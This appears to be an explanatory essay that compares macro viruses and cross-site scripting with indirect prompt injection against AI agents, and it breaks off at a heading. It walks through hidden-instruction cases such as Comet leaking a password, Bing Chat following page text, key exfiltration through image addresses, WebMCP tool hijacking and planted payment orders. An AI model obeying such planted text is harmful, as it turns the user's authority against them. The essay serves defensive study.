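# Active content in browsers and office documents as a precedent for AI agents that read untrusted content

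## What active content is, and what it has in common with text read by an AI agent

Active content is the part of a document, web page or message that a program executes rather than just displays. A web page that updates a share price every few seconds contains active content, as does a spreadsheet that fetches last month's sales when someone opens it. *Guidelines on Active Content and Mobile Code* (Jansen, Winograd and Scarfone, 2008), a handbook for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines active content as electronic documents that can carry out or trigger actions on a computer without the user stepping in. Its examples include web pages with JavaScript, PDF files, spreadsheet formulas and word-processor files with macros.

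Web pages, office files and email began as material to read. By the mid-1990s browsers ran scripts and word processors ran macros, so whoever wrote a page or a file could run instructions on the reader's machine. Virus outbreaks between 1995 and 2000 exploited this, and the makers of browsers and office software have been building defences ever since. The owner of an AI agent is in a similar position to those readers. An agent is a language model that reads material and takes actions through tools, such as clicking, sending mail or running commands, and a sentence in the material can change which actions it takes.

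A script is a sequence of instructions that a program called an interpreter reads and carries out. Web scripts are nearly always written in JavaScript, and their interpreter is part of the browser. A macro is a small program stored in an office document and run by the office application. An attachment is a file sent with an email, which may contain plain text or a macro, or may itself be a program. Code runs with some authority, meaning what the computer permits it to do, and usually inherits it from the logged-in user. A macro in an accountant's copy of Word can therefore open the files that the accountant can open, unless something stops it.

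*Using Active Content and Mobile Code* (Radack, 2008), NIST's short bulletin on the same guidelines, states that loading a document into a word processor can have the same effect as executing a program. Jansen and colleagues add that a web page looks like a brochure or a paper form, which people know how to handle, and that this resemblance "can lull the user into a false sense of security". They also thought a ban on active content impractical for most organisations, because online banks, news sites and research databases relied on it. A ban on untrusted content (anything an agent reads that neither its user nor its operator wrote or vouches for) would be impractical too, because reading other people's pages and emails is most of what people want an agent for.

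### Data and instructions

A computer's memory stores both instructions and data as numbers. Instructions determine what the processor does next, and data is what it works on. You can't tell from a number alone which it is. For example, 195 means "Ã" in one common text encoding and "return from this subroutine" on an Intel processor. An attacker who can get the processor to execute incoming data as instructions has taken over the program.

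In *AI Injection Attacks*, a September 2025 essay on his blog text/plain, Eric Lawrence, who has worked on Internet Explorer and Edge at Microsoft, describes AI agents as the latest in a long line of systems that confuse data with instructions. His first example is the Von Neumann architecture of common computers, in which code and data share one memory; a Harvard architecture keeps them separate. Sharing is convenient, but it makes the buffer overflow possible. A program sets aside a fixed space, the buffer, for some input, such as a file name. If an attacker supplies a longer input, the excess overwrites whatever lies next to the buffer. That may include the address from which the processor will take its next instruction, and by changing it the attacker can make the processor run the input itself. Some twenty years ago processor makers added a feature known as DEP (data execution prevention)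 or NX (no execute), which lets the system mark regions of memory as data that the processor will refuse to run. It is slow work to separate code from data in a design that began by mixing them, and Lawrence notes that the list of such mitigations has only grown since DEP.

Likewise, a single HTML file holds both the text of a page and its scripts. If a forum displays visitors' comments exactly as they arrive, a visitor can submit a script as a comment, and every later reader's browser will run it as though the forum had written it. This is called cross-site scripting. Browser makers tried filters against it, and then the Content Security Policy, which lets a website list the scripts and outside resources its pages may use.

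The confusion of data with commands is older than personal computers. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier gives the example of the AT&T telephone network of the 1960s, where whistling at 2,600 hertz into a pay phone got the caller a free call because voices and switching commands travelled on the same line. AT&T changed the tones, made them more complicated and tried to keep them secret, but the hole remained until Signaling System 7 moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s.

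In all of these cases, the engineers could separate code from content. Scripting languages, as Jansen and colleagues point out, use reserved characters and keywords to distinguish instructions from data. A program can find and remove the macros in a Word file without changing the text of the letter. Ordinary prose has no such markers. "Please send the signed contract to the address below" may be an order to the reader, a quotation of an order to someone else, or a line in a novel, and only the context shows which. Lawrence admits that he does not know whether a language model could have anything like a Harvard architecture.

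### One reading step

Chrome now has a built-in agent, a feature named auto browse. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, a post about how the company tests it, gives the example of a user who asks for help downloading the latest episode of a podcast from a YouTube account. The user doesn't give a web address, so the model infers the site, makes a plan and goes there. Such tasks then involve clicking, scrolling and typing. A browser with a built-in agent like this is called an agentic browser.

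An agent carries out such a task by repeating one step. The software around the model assembles a text, the model continues it, and the software acts on the continuation. The text opens with the system instructions, in which the operator describes how the agent should behave and what tools it has, followed by the user's request. The model's first continuation may be a tool call in a set format, such as a request to open a certain page. The software opens the page and appends its contents to the text. The model then runs again on the whole text, which now contains the operator's instructions, the user's request, the model's own tool call, and the words of whoever wrote the page. It produces another tool call or an answer.

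Before any of this reaches the model, the software converts it into tokens, which are short pieces of text, each with its own number. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". The markers that separate one message from another (system, user, assistant) are tokens too, and two models built on the same base can use quite different ones. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Training makes the markers a strong hint, but nothing checks them in the way that a processor checks whether a region of memory holds data.

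David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes in the Centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model makes no distinction between data and instructions and that "there is only ever 'next token'". In his view, developers who train models to prefer the operator's text, or who highlight the untrusted text, are trying to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks one. He accepts that these measures lower the odds of an attack succeeding.

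### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in untrusted content that the model treats as an instruction. The name dates from September 2022, after Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an order to disregard the task and print a joke phrase, and GPT-3 printed it. Goodside then added a warning to his instructions that the passage might contain text meant to trick the model, but GPT-3 printed the phrase again.

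A day later the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, a website builds a database command by inserting a visitor's input into a string, so a visitor who types part of a command where a name should go can change what the database does. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the input to the database separately. Willison hoped language models could likewise have one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that attacks through the input field still worked on it. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat cross-site scripting and SQL injection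 but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. In April 2023 he added a note to the first article saying that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

In Goodside's examples, the user supplied the hostile text. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues described the case that matters for agents, in which a third party plants the text where the model will later fetch it. They named this indirect prompt injection, and people protecting agents nearly always mean this form when they say "prompt injection". Their central claim is that when a model processes material it has retrieved from outside, this is analogous to executing arbitrary code.

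They tested the claim on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4, and on mock applications with an address book, a memory, and tools for searching and for reading and sending email. For Bing Chat, they put instructions in a web page where visitors would not see them and opened the page with the assistant in the browser's sidebar. The assistant followed the instructions, in most cases for the rest of the conversation, and its filter did not stop instructions that it would have blocked in the chat box. In one mock application, an email caused the model to send the same instructions to the people in the address book. In another, the instructions were stored in the model's memory and took effect again after a reset.

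These are demonstrations without success rates, and their mock tools could not reach any real system. The attacks worked less well on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. Hidden instructions in code comments steered it in small examples but lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

Later findings involve real products rather than mock cases. Willison (2026) reported in July on an attack by Håkon Måløy against Copilot for Word, the AI assistant in Microsoft's word processor. Someone hides instructions in a document that a colleague later uses as source material for a new one. Copilot may treat the hidden text as part of the request, alter the draft, and copy the hidden text into it, so the new document can spread the attack too. NIST's 2008 glossary similarly describes a macro virus as code that is embedded in a document and becomes active when someone handles the document, though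 Måløy's attack needs no macro.

In the same month, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that had broken AI agents within ten days. Their targets ranged from Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, to an agent's stored memory, and Constantin traced all four attacks to one flaw. Work by researchers is weak evidence of what criminals do, and there was a similar lag with personal computers. They went on sale in the late 1970s, and viruses became a serious problem ten to fifteen years later, according to Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*. The essay does not expect agents to have that long before attacks become a serious problem.

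### Four questions

Macros, web scripts and text read by an AI agent differ too much to compare feature by feature, but the same four questions apply to each: what interprets the content, whose authority it acts with, what records its source, and what data can leave the system.

Whether anyone can strip the instructions out beforehand depends on how the content is interpreted. A filter can find instructions written in a fixed grammar, but a language model might follow an instruction however it is worded.

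The harm a successful attack can do depends on the agent's authority. Lawrence and David C both describe the agent as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that holds privileges and that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. To gauge the possible damage, David C suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and asking what the worst outcome would be. Taking the tools away would limit the damage, but Lawrence points out that an agent in a sealed machine without the user's data or credentials cannot book a restaurant, order flowers and mail a reminder, the sort of errand that attracts people to agents.

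Recording the source of text matters because the same words should be treated differently depending on who wrote them. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The recruiter's and the candidate's instructions reach the model in one sequence, and the model has no reliable way to track which came from whom.

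People can easily underestimate what data an agent can leak, because the actions it uses to read can often send data too. Greshake and colleagues showed that a search query or a request for a web address can carry private data to an attacker. Schneier, in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, describes a case where hidden text instructed an assistant to search the user's Google Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use, and add them to the address of an image. Loading the image sends the keys to whoever runs the server.

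| | Macro in a Word file | Script in a web page | Sentence that an agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| What interprets it? | The office application's macro interpreter, by a fixed grammar | The browser's JavaScript interpreter, by a fixed grammar | The language model, which continues a sequence of tokens |
| With whose authority does it act? | The logged-in user's | That of the website whose page contains it, including the user's session there | The agent's: every tool, login and file open to it |
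| What records its source? | The Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet | The page's origin: scheme, host name and port | Nothing binding inside the model; role markers are hints |
| What can leave? | Whatever the user's account can read and send | Data from that website, to any server that the site's policy does not rule out | Whatever the tools can read, through mail, searches, web addresses or images |

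Scripts are the most restricted of these, because browsers tie each script to its origin and keep it from reading other sites' content (the same-origin policy). An agent with the user's logins is closer to a macro. Unlike with early macros, though, the software around the model has a record of which page or email each piece of text came from, even if the model mixes up the sources, and can refuse an action on that basis.

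Someone protecting an agent can use the four answers to decide which inputs it should not read while it holds private data, and which tools to remove or put behind a person's approval. Someone assessing an agent can use them to sort a vendor's assurances by whether they depend on the model or on the surrounding software. A model that usually ignores planted instructions makes an attack less likely to succeed, but a limit in the surrounding software holds even when the model fails. An assessor should ask to see that limit before accepting any claim that a product "stops" prompt injection.

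## Listing every input that can act as an instruction

Protecting an agent has to start with a list of everything it reads, because a defence covers only the inputs its designer thought of. The makers of office software and browsers had the same task in the 1990s, and their lists repeatedly left things out. People assumed a format was only for reading, then learned, often from a malware outbreak, that part of it could run as code.

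### Word macros and web scripts

Word for Windows had a macro language from its first release in 1989, meant for chores such as filling in form letters. In the summer of 1995, Concept, the first macro virus to spread widely, showed that documents could carry viruses, contrary to years of standard advice that viruses travelled only in programs and on the start-up sectors of floppy disks. When someone opened an infected file, its macros copied themselves into Word's global template, which Word loads whenever it starts, and from there into documents the person saved later. Concept did no damage beyond copying itself. Microsoft accidentally shipped it on a CD-ROM. By 1998 there were more than 1,000 macro viruses for Word and other products, according to CERT/CC (1999), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of computer attacks.

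Web pages gained scripts at about the same time, when Netscape added JavaScript to Navigator 2 and released test versions in late 1995. Netscape did not let scripts open files on the visitor's disk, so they never had as much access to the machine as Word macros did. But site owners were slow to notice that text submitted by visitors could now contain scripts. Any site that displayed this text unaltered was open to cross-site scripting, and general warnings reached site owners only in early 2000. In 2005 the Samy worm used cross-site scripting to copy itself across MySpace.

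### Melissa

Melissa was a Word macro virus like Concept, but it could also send email. Its author, David L. Smith, released it in March 1999 by posting an infected Word document to a sex newsgroup from a stolen America Online account. The message hinted at passwords for adult websites, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002).

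After that it travelled mostly by email. CERT/CC (1999), which began receiving reports on the afternoon of Friday 26 March, described a message sent by someone who had the recipient in an address book. The message had the sender's full name in the subject line, a note saying that this was the document the recipient had asked for, and a Word file attached. Nothing happened unless the recipient opened the file in Word 97 or Word 2000 with macros switched on.

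Once running, the macro lowered Word's security setting so that Word would not warn the user about macros again. It then checked the Windows registry, the system's database of settings, for a mark showing that it had already mailed itself. If it found none, it used Microsoft Outlook to send the infected document to the first 50 entries in every address book the user could read. If an entry was a mailing list, everyone on it received a copy. Finally, the macro wrote the mark and copied itself into the global template, so every new document the user created carried it too.

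Melissa worked without any new security flaw, because Microsoft had designed Word to run macros as the user and Outlook to send mail as the user. As a result, Melissa could also leak documents, which Smith may not have planned. If an infected user shared one of their own documents with a colleague who opened it, Melissa could mail that document, confidential or not, to 50 of the colleague's contacts.

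Melissa also showed how hard it was to find the active part of a file. A cautious user could open an infected document with macros disabled and check Word's own list of its macros, but Melissa would not appear there because its code was attached to the document-open event. Two months later, Melissa began to spread in files ending in .RTF. Someone had renamed an infected Word file, and virus scanners skipped .RTF files by default because true RTF files cannot contain macros.

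By Monday 29 March Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers at over 300 organisations, counting only first-hand reports to CERT/CC. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. The cost is much less certain. Smith accepted a figure of more than $80 million in his plea agreement, but lawyers negotiated that figure. Keith Rhodes of the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, testified in *Information Security* (1999) that nobody had data on the working time or information lost.

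### ILOVEYOU

The next outbreak did not depend on Word. On 4 May 2000 people began to receive emails with the subject "ILOVEYOU", again from someone they knew. The attachment was named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.VBS. Windows does not always display the last part of a file name, as the University of Queensland (2000) warned the next day, so the attachment might look like a text file. It was a Visual Basic Script program, and when the recipient opened it, the Windows Scripting Host ran it. This component executes script files with the user's authority, and few office workers would have had any reason to know it was there.

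The worm mailed itself to every entry in every address book, again through Outlook. It also searched the hard disk and any shared network drives for certain types of file. AusCERT's *CERT Advisory CA-2000-04 Love Letter Worm* (2000), an Australian reprint of the first warning, lists every type. The worm replaced JPEG pictures with copies of itself that had the old names with ".vbs" added. A colleague who double-clicked what looked like a photograph on a shared drive would start the worm again. The worm hid music files and put a copy of itself next to each. It could also travel through an internet chat program, and it changed the browser's start page to fetch a second program, which stole passwords. The accounts meant to collect those passwords went out of service early in the attack.

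By 2 p.m. US Eastern time on the first day of the ILOVEYOU worm, 250 sites had reported some 300,000 affected systems. By 8 May, CERT/CC (2000) had reports of more than 500,000 from over 650 sites. Jack Brock told the Senate in GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000) that the worm spread faster than Melissa because it began during the working week and sent itself to everyone in the address book instead of the first 50. The US Veterans Health Administration received 7 million copies, compared with 750,000 messages during Melissa, and parts of the health department had no working email for up to six days.

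Estimates of the worldwide damage ranged from $100 million to more than $10 billion, and Brock said his office had no basis for choosing among them. The same caution applies to often-repeated figures in the middle, such as the $6.7 billion that RFE/RL attributed to the firm Computer Economics.

Many agencies responded by deleting mail with "ILOVEYOU" in the subject line. Variants with subjects such as "Joke" and "Mother's Day" got past the filters, and the US Defense Department counted at least 14 versions. At some agencies the filters also deleted warnings about the virus, because they mentioned it by name. Two weeks after the worm appeared, Brock advised users to learn that attachments are not always what they seem, and never to open one ending in ".exe" unless sure of it, although the worm's own attachment ended in ".vbs".

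### Parts recognised late

By then, administrators knew to check documents for macros and attachments for script file extensions. Over the next two decades, attackers turned to other features of ordinary files, some of them older than Melissa.

Excel 4.0 macros date from 1992, a year before Microsoft introduced the macro language that replaced them. Excel kept running them so that old spreadsheets would still work. The macros are formulas in the cells of a special sheet, so a tool that looked only for the newer kind could miss them. Criminals used them heavily around 2020, and Microsoft switched them off by default in early 2022.

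Dynamic Data Exchange, a Windows mechanism from the 1980s, lets one program request data from another. A field in a Word document can make such a request, and can start the other program if it is not running. In October 2017 researchers showed that a document with this kind of field and no macro could launch commands if the user clicked through Word's prompts. Microsoft disabled the feature in Word that December.

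Adobe added JavaScript to PDF files in the late 1990s, mainly so that forms could add up their own totals. Most people still thought of a PDF as a picture of a printed page, and about ten years later PDFs with hostile scripts were a standard means of attack. A Word document can contain the address of a remote template instead of the template itself, and Word fetches the template when the user opens the document. A scanner that examines the document on arrival misses any macro in the template, because the macro is still on the attacker's server.

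Follina, a flaw that became public in May 2022, combined this kind of fetching with a program not usually associated with documents. Word followed an outside reference to a web page, and a link in the page opened a Windows troubleshooting tool, which ran the attacker's commands. The attack worked with macros disabled. Microsoft had announced a few months earlier that Office would block macros from the internet by default.

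In each of these cases, the dangerous part was a specific element of the file format, such as a type of sheet, a type of field, or an address pointing outside the file. Once someone identified it, scanner developers could write a rule to detect it, and the rule stayed useful. The list of such elements was longer than expected, but it was finite because programmers had written every interpreter that acted on them.

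### What an agent reads

No such list exists for an agent, because any sentence in any language may act as an instruction to the model. Listing sentences as an active format would be accurate but would not help.

One can list the routes by which text reaches the model and who can write to each. The surest way to do this is to log the text that the surrounding software gives the model over several days of ordinary work, then mark who could have written each piece. Most people who do this will probably find more routes than they expected.

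A single web page can contain instructions in its visible text, in HTML comments, in metadata such as the page's description, and in headers, which the web server sends ahead of the page and the browser doesn't display. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that about 70% of the planted instructions they collected were in non-visible parts like these. Such parts reach the model if the tool that fetches the page passes on the raw response, but not if it extracts only the displayed text.

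Anyone who knows a user's email address can send them mail. In a laboratory test from August 2026, Gibney hid text in an email and took over a summariser that had no protection (*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*). Calendar entries are a less obvious input because they look like the user's own data, even when they come from an invitation someone else wrote. Second Thoughts describes 14 attacks on assistants built on Google's Gemini model, which researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2025. Some came in through a calendar invitation, and others through an email or a shared document. The effects included taking information from the victim's inbox, connecting their computer to a video call, and turning on the heating.

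Assistants increasingly read mail and prepare summaries without being asked. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) noted that an attack through the data or tools a model uses may be possible without any input from the user. The arrival of a message can be enough to attack such an assistant, whereas Melissa required the user to open an infected document.

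| Input | Who can write it | What the user normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed text of a web page | The site's owner, and on forums, shops and job boards any contributor | The visible text, though not white-on-white or tiny text |
| HTML comments, metadata and headers | The site's owner, or anyone who has broken into the site | Nothing |
| Email and attachments | Anyone who has the address | The message, without its hidden text |
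| Calendar entry | Anyone who can send an invitation | The title and time, and the description if they open it |
| Shared document, including its title, author and comment fields | Everyone with editing rights, and the authors of anything pasted in | The main text |
| Code repository | Contributors, authors of the packages it uses, and often anyone who can report a bug | The files they happen to open |
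| Names, descriptions and results of tools | Whoever supplies the tool, and the sources it draws on | Often only that the agent used it |
| The agent's stored memory | The agent, from any of the inputs above | Nothing, unless they look |

The table sorts inputs by who wrote them because file type indicates little about risk. A plain text file from a stranger can steer an agent, while a spreadsheet full of macros from the user's own finance department may be harmless to it.

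### Pages that offer tools

Tool descriptions need particular care because a model must read them to do its work. A tool normally comes with a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it takes. The model uses these to decide whether to call the tool and, if it does, reads whatever the tool returns.

So far, the operator of an agent has usually chosen its tools. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, has a draft called WebMCP that would let web pages supply them. For example, an airline's page could register a function for searching flights, and an agent in the browser could call it without having to find the right boxes and buttons. This would be faster for the user, but whoever keeps the inventory would have to count every page the agent visits as a possible source of tools.

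Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined the draft in a real browser in *WebMCP-Phalanx* and concluded that its weaknesses come from the design, whichever model the agent uses. A commercial web page typically runs scripts from advertisers and analytics firms alongside the site's own, and the browser treats them all as one origin. The draft's list of tools does not record who registered each one, so a tampered advertising script can claim a tool's name before the site does, withdraw the site's tool, or replace it with its own. In the tests, the attacks that withdrew or replaced a tool succeeded every time.

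The researchers found other gaps. Many sites change what is on the screen without loading a new page, and tools registered for the earlier view stay available. A tool declared as read-only can also send data out when the agent calls it.

They built a defence in which the browser gives each script a credential for the tools it registered, and a second model with no tools of its own inspects the wording. The defence stopped all of the withdrawing and overwriting, all 80 attempts to place instructions in a tool's description, and 78 of 80 attempts to place them in what the tool returned. In the two failures, the main model called a tool because of its name before the inspection was complete. A list of inputs that included descriptions and results but not names would have missed these failures. The credentials also don't show whether a script is trustworthy, since a tampered advertising script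 gets a valid one for any tool it registers.

This preprint is about a draft standard, which the W3C can still change. The order of events resembles 1995, when sites gained scripts before their owners had worked out who could write to a page.

### The Comet case beside Melissa

In August 2025 the browser maker Brave published a report on Perplexity's rival browser Comet, which has a built-in AI agent. When a user asked Comet to summarise a page, it passed part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment so that a person reading the thread would not notice them, and then asked Comet for a summary. According to Second Thoughts, the agent generated a temporary password for the test user's Perplexity account and shared it with the attacker. The researchers warned that a similar comment could send the agent to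 the user's bank or saved passwords.

| Stage | Melissa (1999) | Comet (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim did | Opened a Word file from someone they knew | Asked the browser to summarise a Reddit page |
| Where the instructions were | In a macro attached to the opening of the document | In a comment by another visitor |
| What acted on them | Word's macro interpreter, if macros were on | The language model that was writing the summary |
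| Authority | The user's: Word settings, files and Outlook | The user's: the browser's tools and the user's account |
| What happened | Lowered security settings, infected the global template, mailed the document to 50 contacts per address book | Generated a temporary password and gave it to the attacker |
| How it spread | Through mail and each new document | It did not |
| Reported scale | More than 100,000 computers in three days | One demonstration with a simulated victim |

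The first five rows match closely. In both cases the victim did something ordinary, and software acted on a stranger's instructions with the victim's authority. Comet's users were, if anything, in a weaker position. Word could warn that a file contained macros, but Comet's users would have had no warning that a page contained instructions, and summarising pages is one of the main reasons to have such a browser.

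The comparison does not hold in the last two rows. Brave showed that one victim could lose an account, but did not try to make the attack copy itself. Self-copying is possible in principle, because Greshake and colleagues had already made a planted email forward itself in a mock application. But an attack on a language model is less reliable than a macro like Melissa, which did the same thing on every suitable machine. A planted sentence may work on one model and fail on the next, or fail on a second try. A worm of this kind would lose copies at every step, and would need enough successes per victim to keep spreading.

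### What scans of the web have found

In April 2026, Google published the first results of a search for instructions planted on public web pages. Its staff searched Common Crawl, which archives 2 to 3 billion web pages each month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They then used Gemini to assess whether each passage seemed out of place on its page, and checked the remaining cases by hand.

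Most of the instructions were mild. Some authors wanted assistants to change their tone as a joke, or to add a note of context to any summary. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them. Other sites tried to keep agents away, and one directed them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of the instructions were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, though the staff thought the deletion attempt was unlikely to work. The staff did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

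Google also repeated the search on several snapshots and reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no count for either month, so the increase could be thirty pages or thirty thousand. Three months is also a short period, and a few busy site owners could account for much of the increase.

Khodayari and colleagues measured how common planted instructions were at a slightly earlier date. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, some 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, for 3,963 phrases. They found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts. They found another 3,300 or so using other search engines, which scan internet addresses instead of following links.

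Site operators wrote about 80% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample, and more than half of those were in headers. The most common template in the whole collection was a request for random numbers. Much of this looks like website owners trying to annoy, detect or repel bots that copy their content, which is a different problem from a criminal attacking the bot's user. Contributors such as writers of job advertisements wrote another 18%. Visitor comments, the route used in the Comet case, contained 1.8%, or 220 instructions on 127 pages.

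Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions worked by running 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise a page. Compliance was highest, at up to 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. The trials only covered summarisation, and most of the instructions were crude, so the results are weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed by tailoring the text to one agent and trying many versions.

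Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes more alarming cases from ten live sites that the security company Forcepoint found in its own monitoring. One page contained a hidden instruction to make a $5,000 PayPal payment, with steps for confirming it. Another had metadata that directed payments to a donation link, and a third had a visible instruction for agents with command-line access to delete files. Sewani noticed the same templates on several sites and thought this was a sign of organised tools.

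A simpler explanation for the shared wording is that site owners copy a few well-known phrases from each other. This fits Khodayari and colleagues' finding that 54 templates made up 95% of their cases. Several of Forcepoint's ten also read like jokes or tests. They include a request for a poem about corn, an instruction to scatter the word "cows" through the summary, and an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the prize in a hacking contest. The payment order is harder to dismiss, but Sewani does not report that any agent paid.

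In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, described a better example of criminal use. A page advertised "military" glasses with a fake discount and fake customer comments. Hidden text on the page told any AI system reviewing the ad that the ad had already passed inspection. Whoever wrote it had a clear financial motive and was targeting a particular kind of AI system. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled a working ad checker. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against these pages, so they have a reason to present the threat as serious.

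Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint findings, reports that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The work of Khodayari and colleagues does not contradict this.

All of these searches began with known phrases, which also appear in text that isn't meant to instruct an agent. Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 matches on Common Crawl and kept fewer than half after checking, since the rest were tutorials, documentation, news stories and similar text. Sewani had the same problem, because articles that explain an attack use the attacker's words. US agencies also had this problem in 2000, when their filters removed the warnings about ILOVEYOU. Phrase searches also miss instructions in unfamiliar wording, so every count here is a minimum.

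### Are agents in a quiet decade?

Second Thoughts uses the ten or more quiet years before PC viruses to explain why so few attacks on agents have appeared. Agents are new, there is little money in attacking them yet, and criminals are often slow to adopt new methods. After those quiet years, Windows 95 gave virus writers many users and a system in which any program could change any file. Antivirus firms countered each trick as it appeared. When they checked whether program files had grown longer, the Chernobyl virus hid in the unused space inside files, and by one estimate it reached sixty million computers. The fix was a different operating system, Windows NT, and moving users to its descendants took until Windows XP in the 2000s.

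The low counts in the scans fit this account. When the essay appeared in 2025, its writer knew of no real attacks except research papers with hidden requests for a good review. The fake advertisement and the payment order have since been reported, but few real attacks are documented.

The length of the lull is the weak part of the argument. Most personal computers of the 1980s were not connected to anything, and a virus spread when a person carried a floppy disk to another machine. Word macros are a closer parallel to agents. The Concept virus appeared six years after the first release of the macro language, but only three years later there were over 1,000 macro viruses. Melissa, which could send itself through Outlook 98 or Outlook 2000, appeared within a year or so of Outlook 98. The lull ended once macros could reach the mail program and most offices were online, whereas an agent has the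 mail, the browser and the network from the day its owner installs it.

The essay acknowledges that the comparison is also too hopeful. In 1995, engineers already knew how to build an operating system that kept programs apart, and Microsoft's problem was moving its customers to one. Nobody has an equivalent design for a general-purpose agent. However, companies now detect malicious activity and release fixes much faster than they did in 1995, and a company that runs an agent on its own servers can update it for everyone overnight.

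The scans cannot show how rare attacks are overall, because they covered only public web pages. Common Crawl has almost no social media, since it skips pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, and it has no private mail, calendars or shared documents. Melissa and ILOVEYOU spread mainly by email, so a search of public web pages during those outbreaks would have found very little of either. An operator whose agent reads a mailbox should therefore estimate the danger from the mail that arrives there, and treat the low counts as evidence about web pages only.

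## Separating instructions from data

Once an operator knows what an agent reads, the next step is to make the model treat all of it as data. Websites had the same problem with text that visitors typed into them. By 2000, web developers had a method that works for every possible input, and since then they have had to find the pages where someone forgot to apply it. For language models, engineers have so far built only partial substitutes.

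### A comment that becomes part of the page

Suppose a cookery site lets visitors comment on its recipes. The server builds each page from a template with a gap for comments, and pastes in whatever the visitors typed. One of them types this:

`I <b>love</b> this soup`

Other visitors see the word "love" in bold, without the angle brackets, because their browsers read `<b>` as the start of bold text. The commenter has used a box meant for text to write markup, the code from which a browser builds the page. Bold type is harmless, but markup also includes a tag for scripts, so the same box leaves the site open to cross-site scripting.

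*CERT Advisory CA-2000-02 Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests*, which CERT/CC and four US government bodies published in February 2000, warned site owners that attackers could insert scripts into their pages. Discussion boards had guarded against scripts in messages for years, but many other sites had overlooked the risk in pages that repeat a visitor's own input, such as a search page that displays the search term, because they assumed visitors would not attack themselves. But an attacker can put a script in a link to the site. When a victim clicks the link, the browser sends the script to the site as a search term, and the site returns it in a genuine page. The browser then runs the script as the site's own code, so the script can read whatever the victim types into a form there. The name "cross-site" scripting comes from this mixing of one site's code into another site's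 page. Encrypted connections did not help, because the page really did come from the site.

CERT/CC had no reports of real attacks at the time. It told users that they could disable scripts or be more selective about which links they followed, but acknowledged that neither was a complete solution and left the fix to developers.

### Escaping, character by character

Developers repair the soup page by escaping the comment. Before the server pastes the comment into the page, it replaces each character that has a special meaning in HTML with a code that displays that character.

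| Character | What it can do in a page | Code that displays it |
|---|---|---|
| `&` | Starts a code like the ones in this column | `&amp;` |
| `<` | Starts a tag | `&lt;` |
| `>` | Ends a tag | `&gt;` |
| `"` | Ends a value in double quotation marks inside a tag | `&quot;` |
| `'` | Ends a value in single quotation marks inside a tag | `&#39;` |

The server now sends `I &lt;b&gt;love&lt;/b&gt; this soup`, and visitors see what the commenter typed, brackets included. The server has to replace `&` first, or it would garble the codes it had just inserted.

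This works because of how the browser's parser reads a page, one character at a time, under rules that the HTML standard sets out in full. The parser begins in a state for ordinary text, where it puts "I" and the space on the page. In the original comment, the next character is `<`, and a `<` followed by a letter makes the parser start reading a tag. In the escaped comment, the next character is `&`, so the parser reads on to the semicolon, looks up `lt`, puts a "<" on the page and goes back to ordinary text. It does not check whether that "<" might open a tag, so it treats the "b" that follows as ordinary text.

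If a comment contains no raw `<`, the parser treats all of it as ordinary text, so a developer can be sure of this for any comment, in any language, without reading it.

Escaping the five special characters reliably protects only text that sits between tags. If a site lets visitors add a link, the address may begin with `javascript:`, which makes the browser run the rest as a script and contains none of the five characters. CERT/CC also warned that a page should state its character set, since a browser that assumed a different one might find special characters the server had missed. Each place in a page where outside text could go needed its own rule, and developers had to know which one applied.

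### The Samy worm

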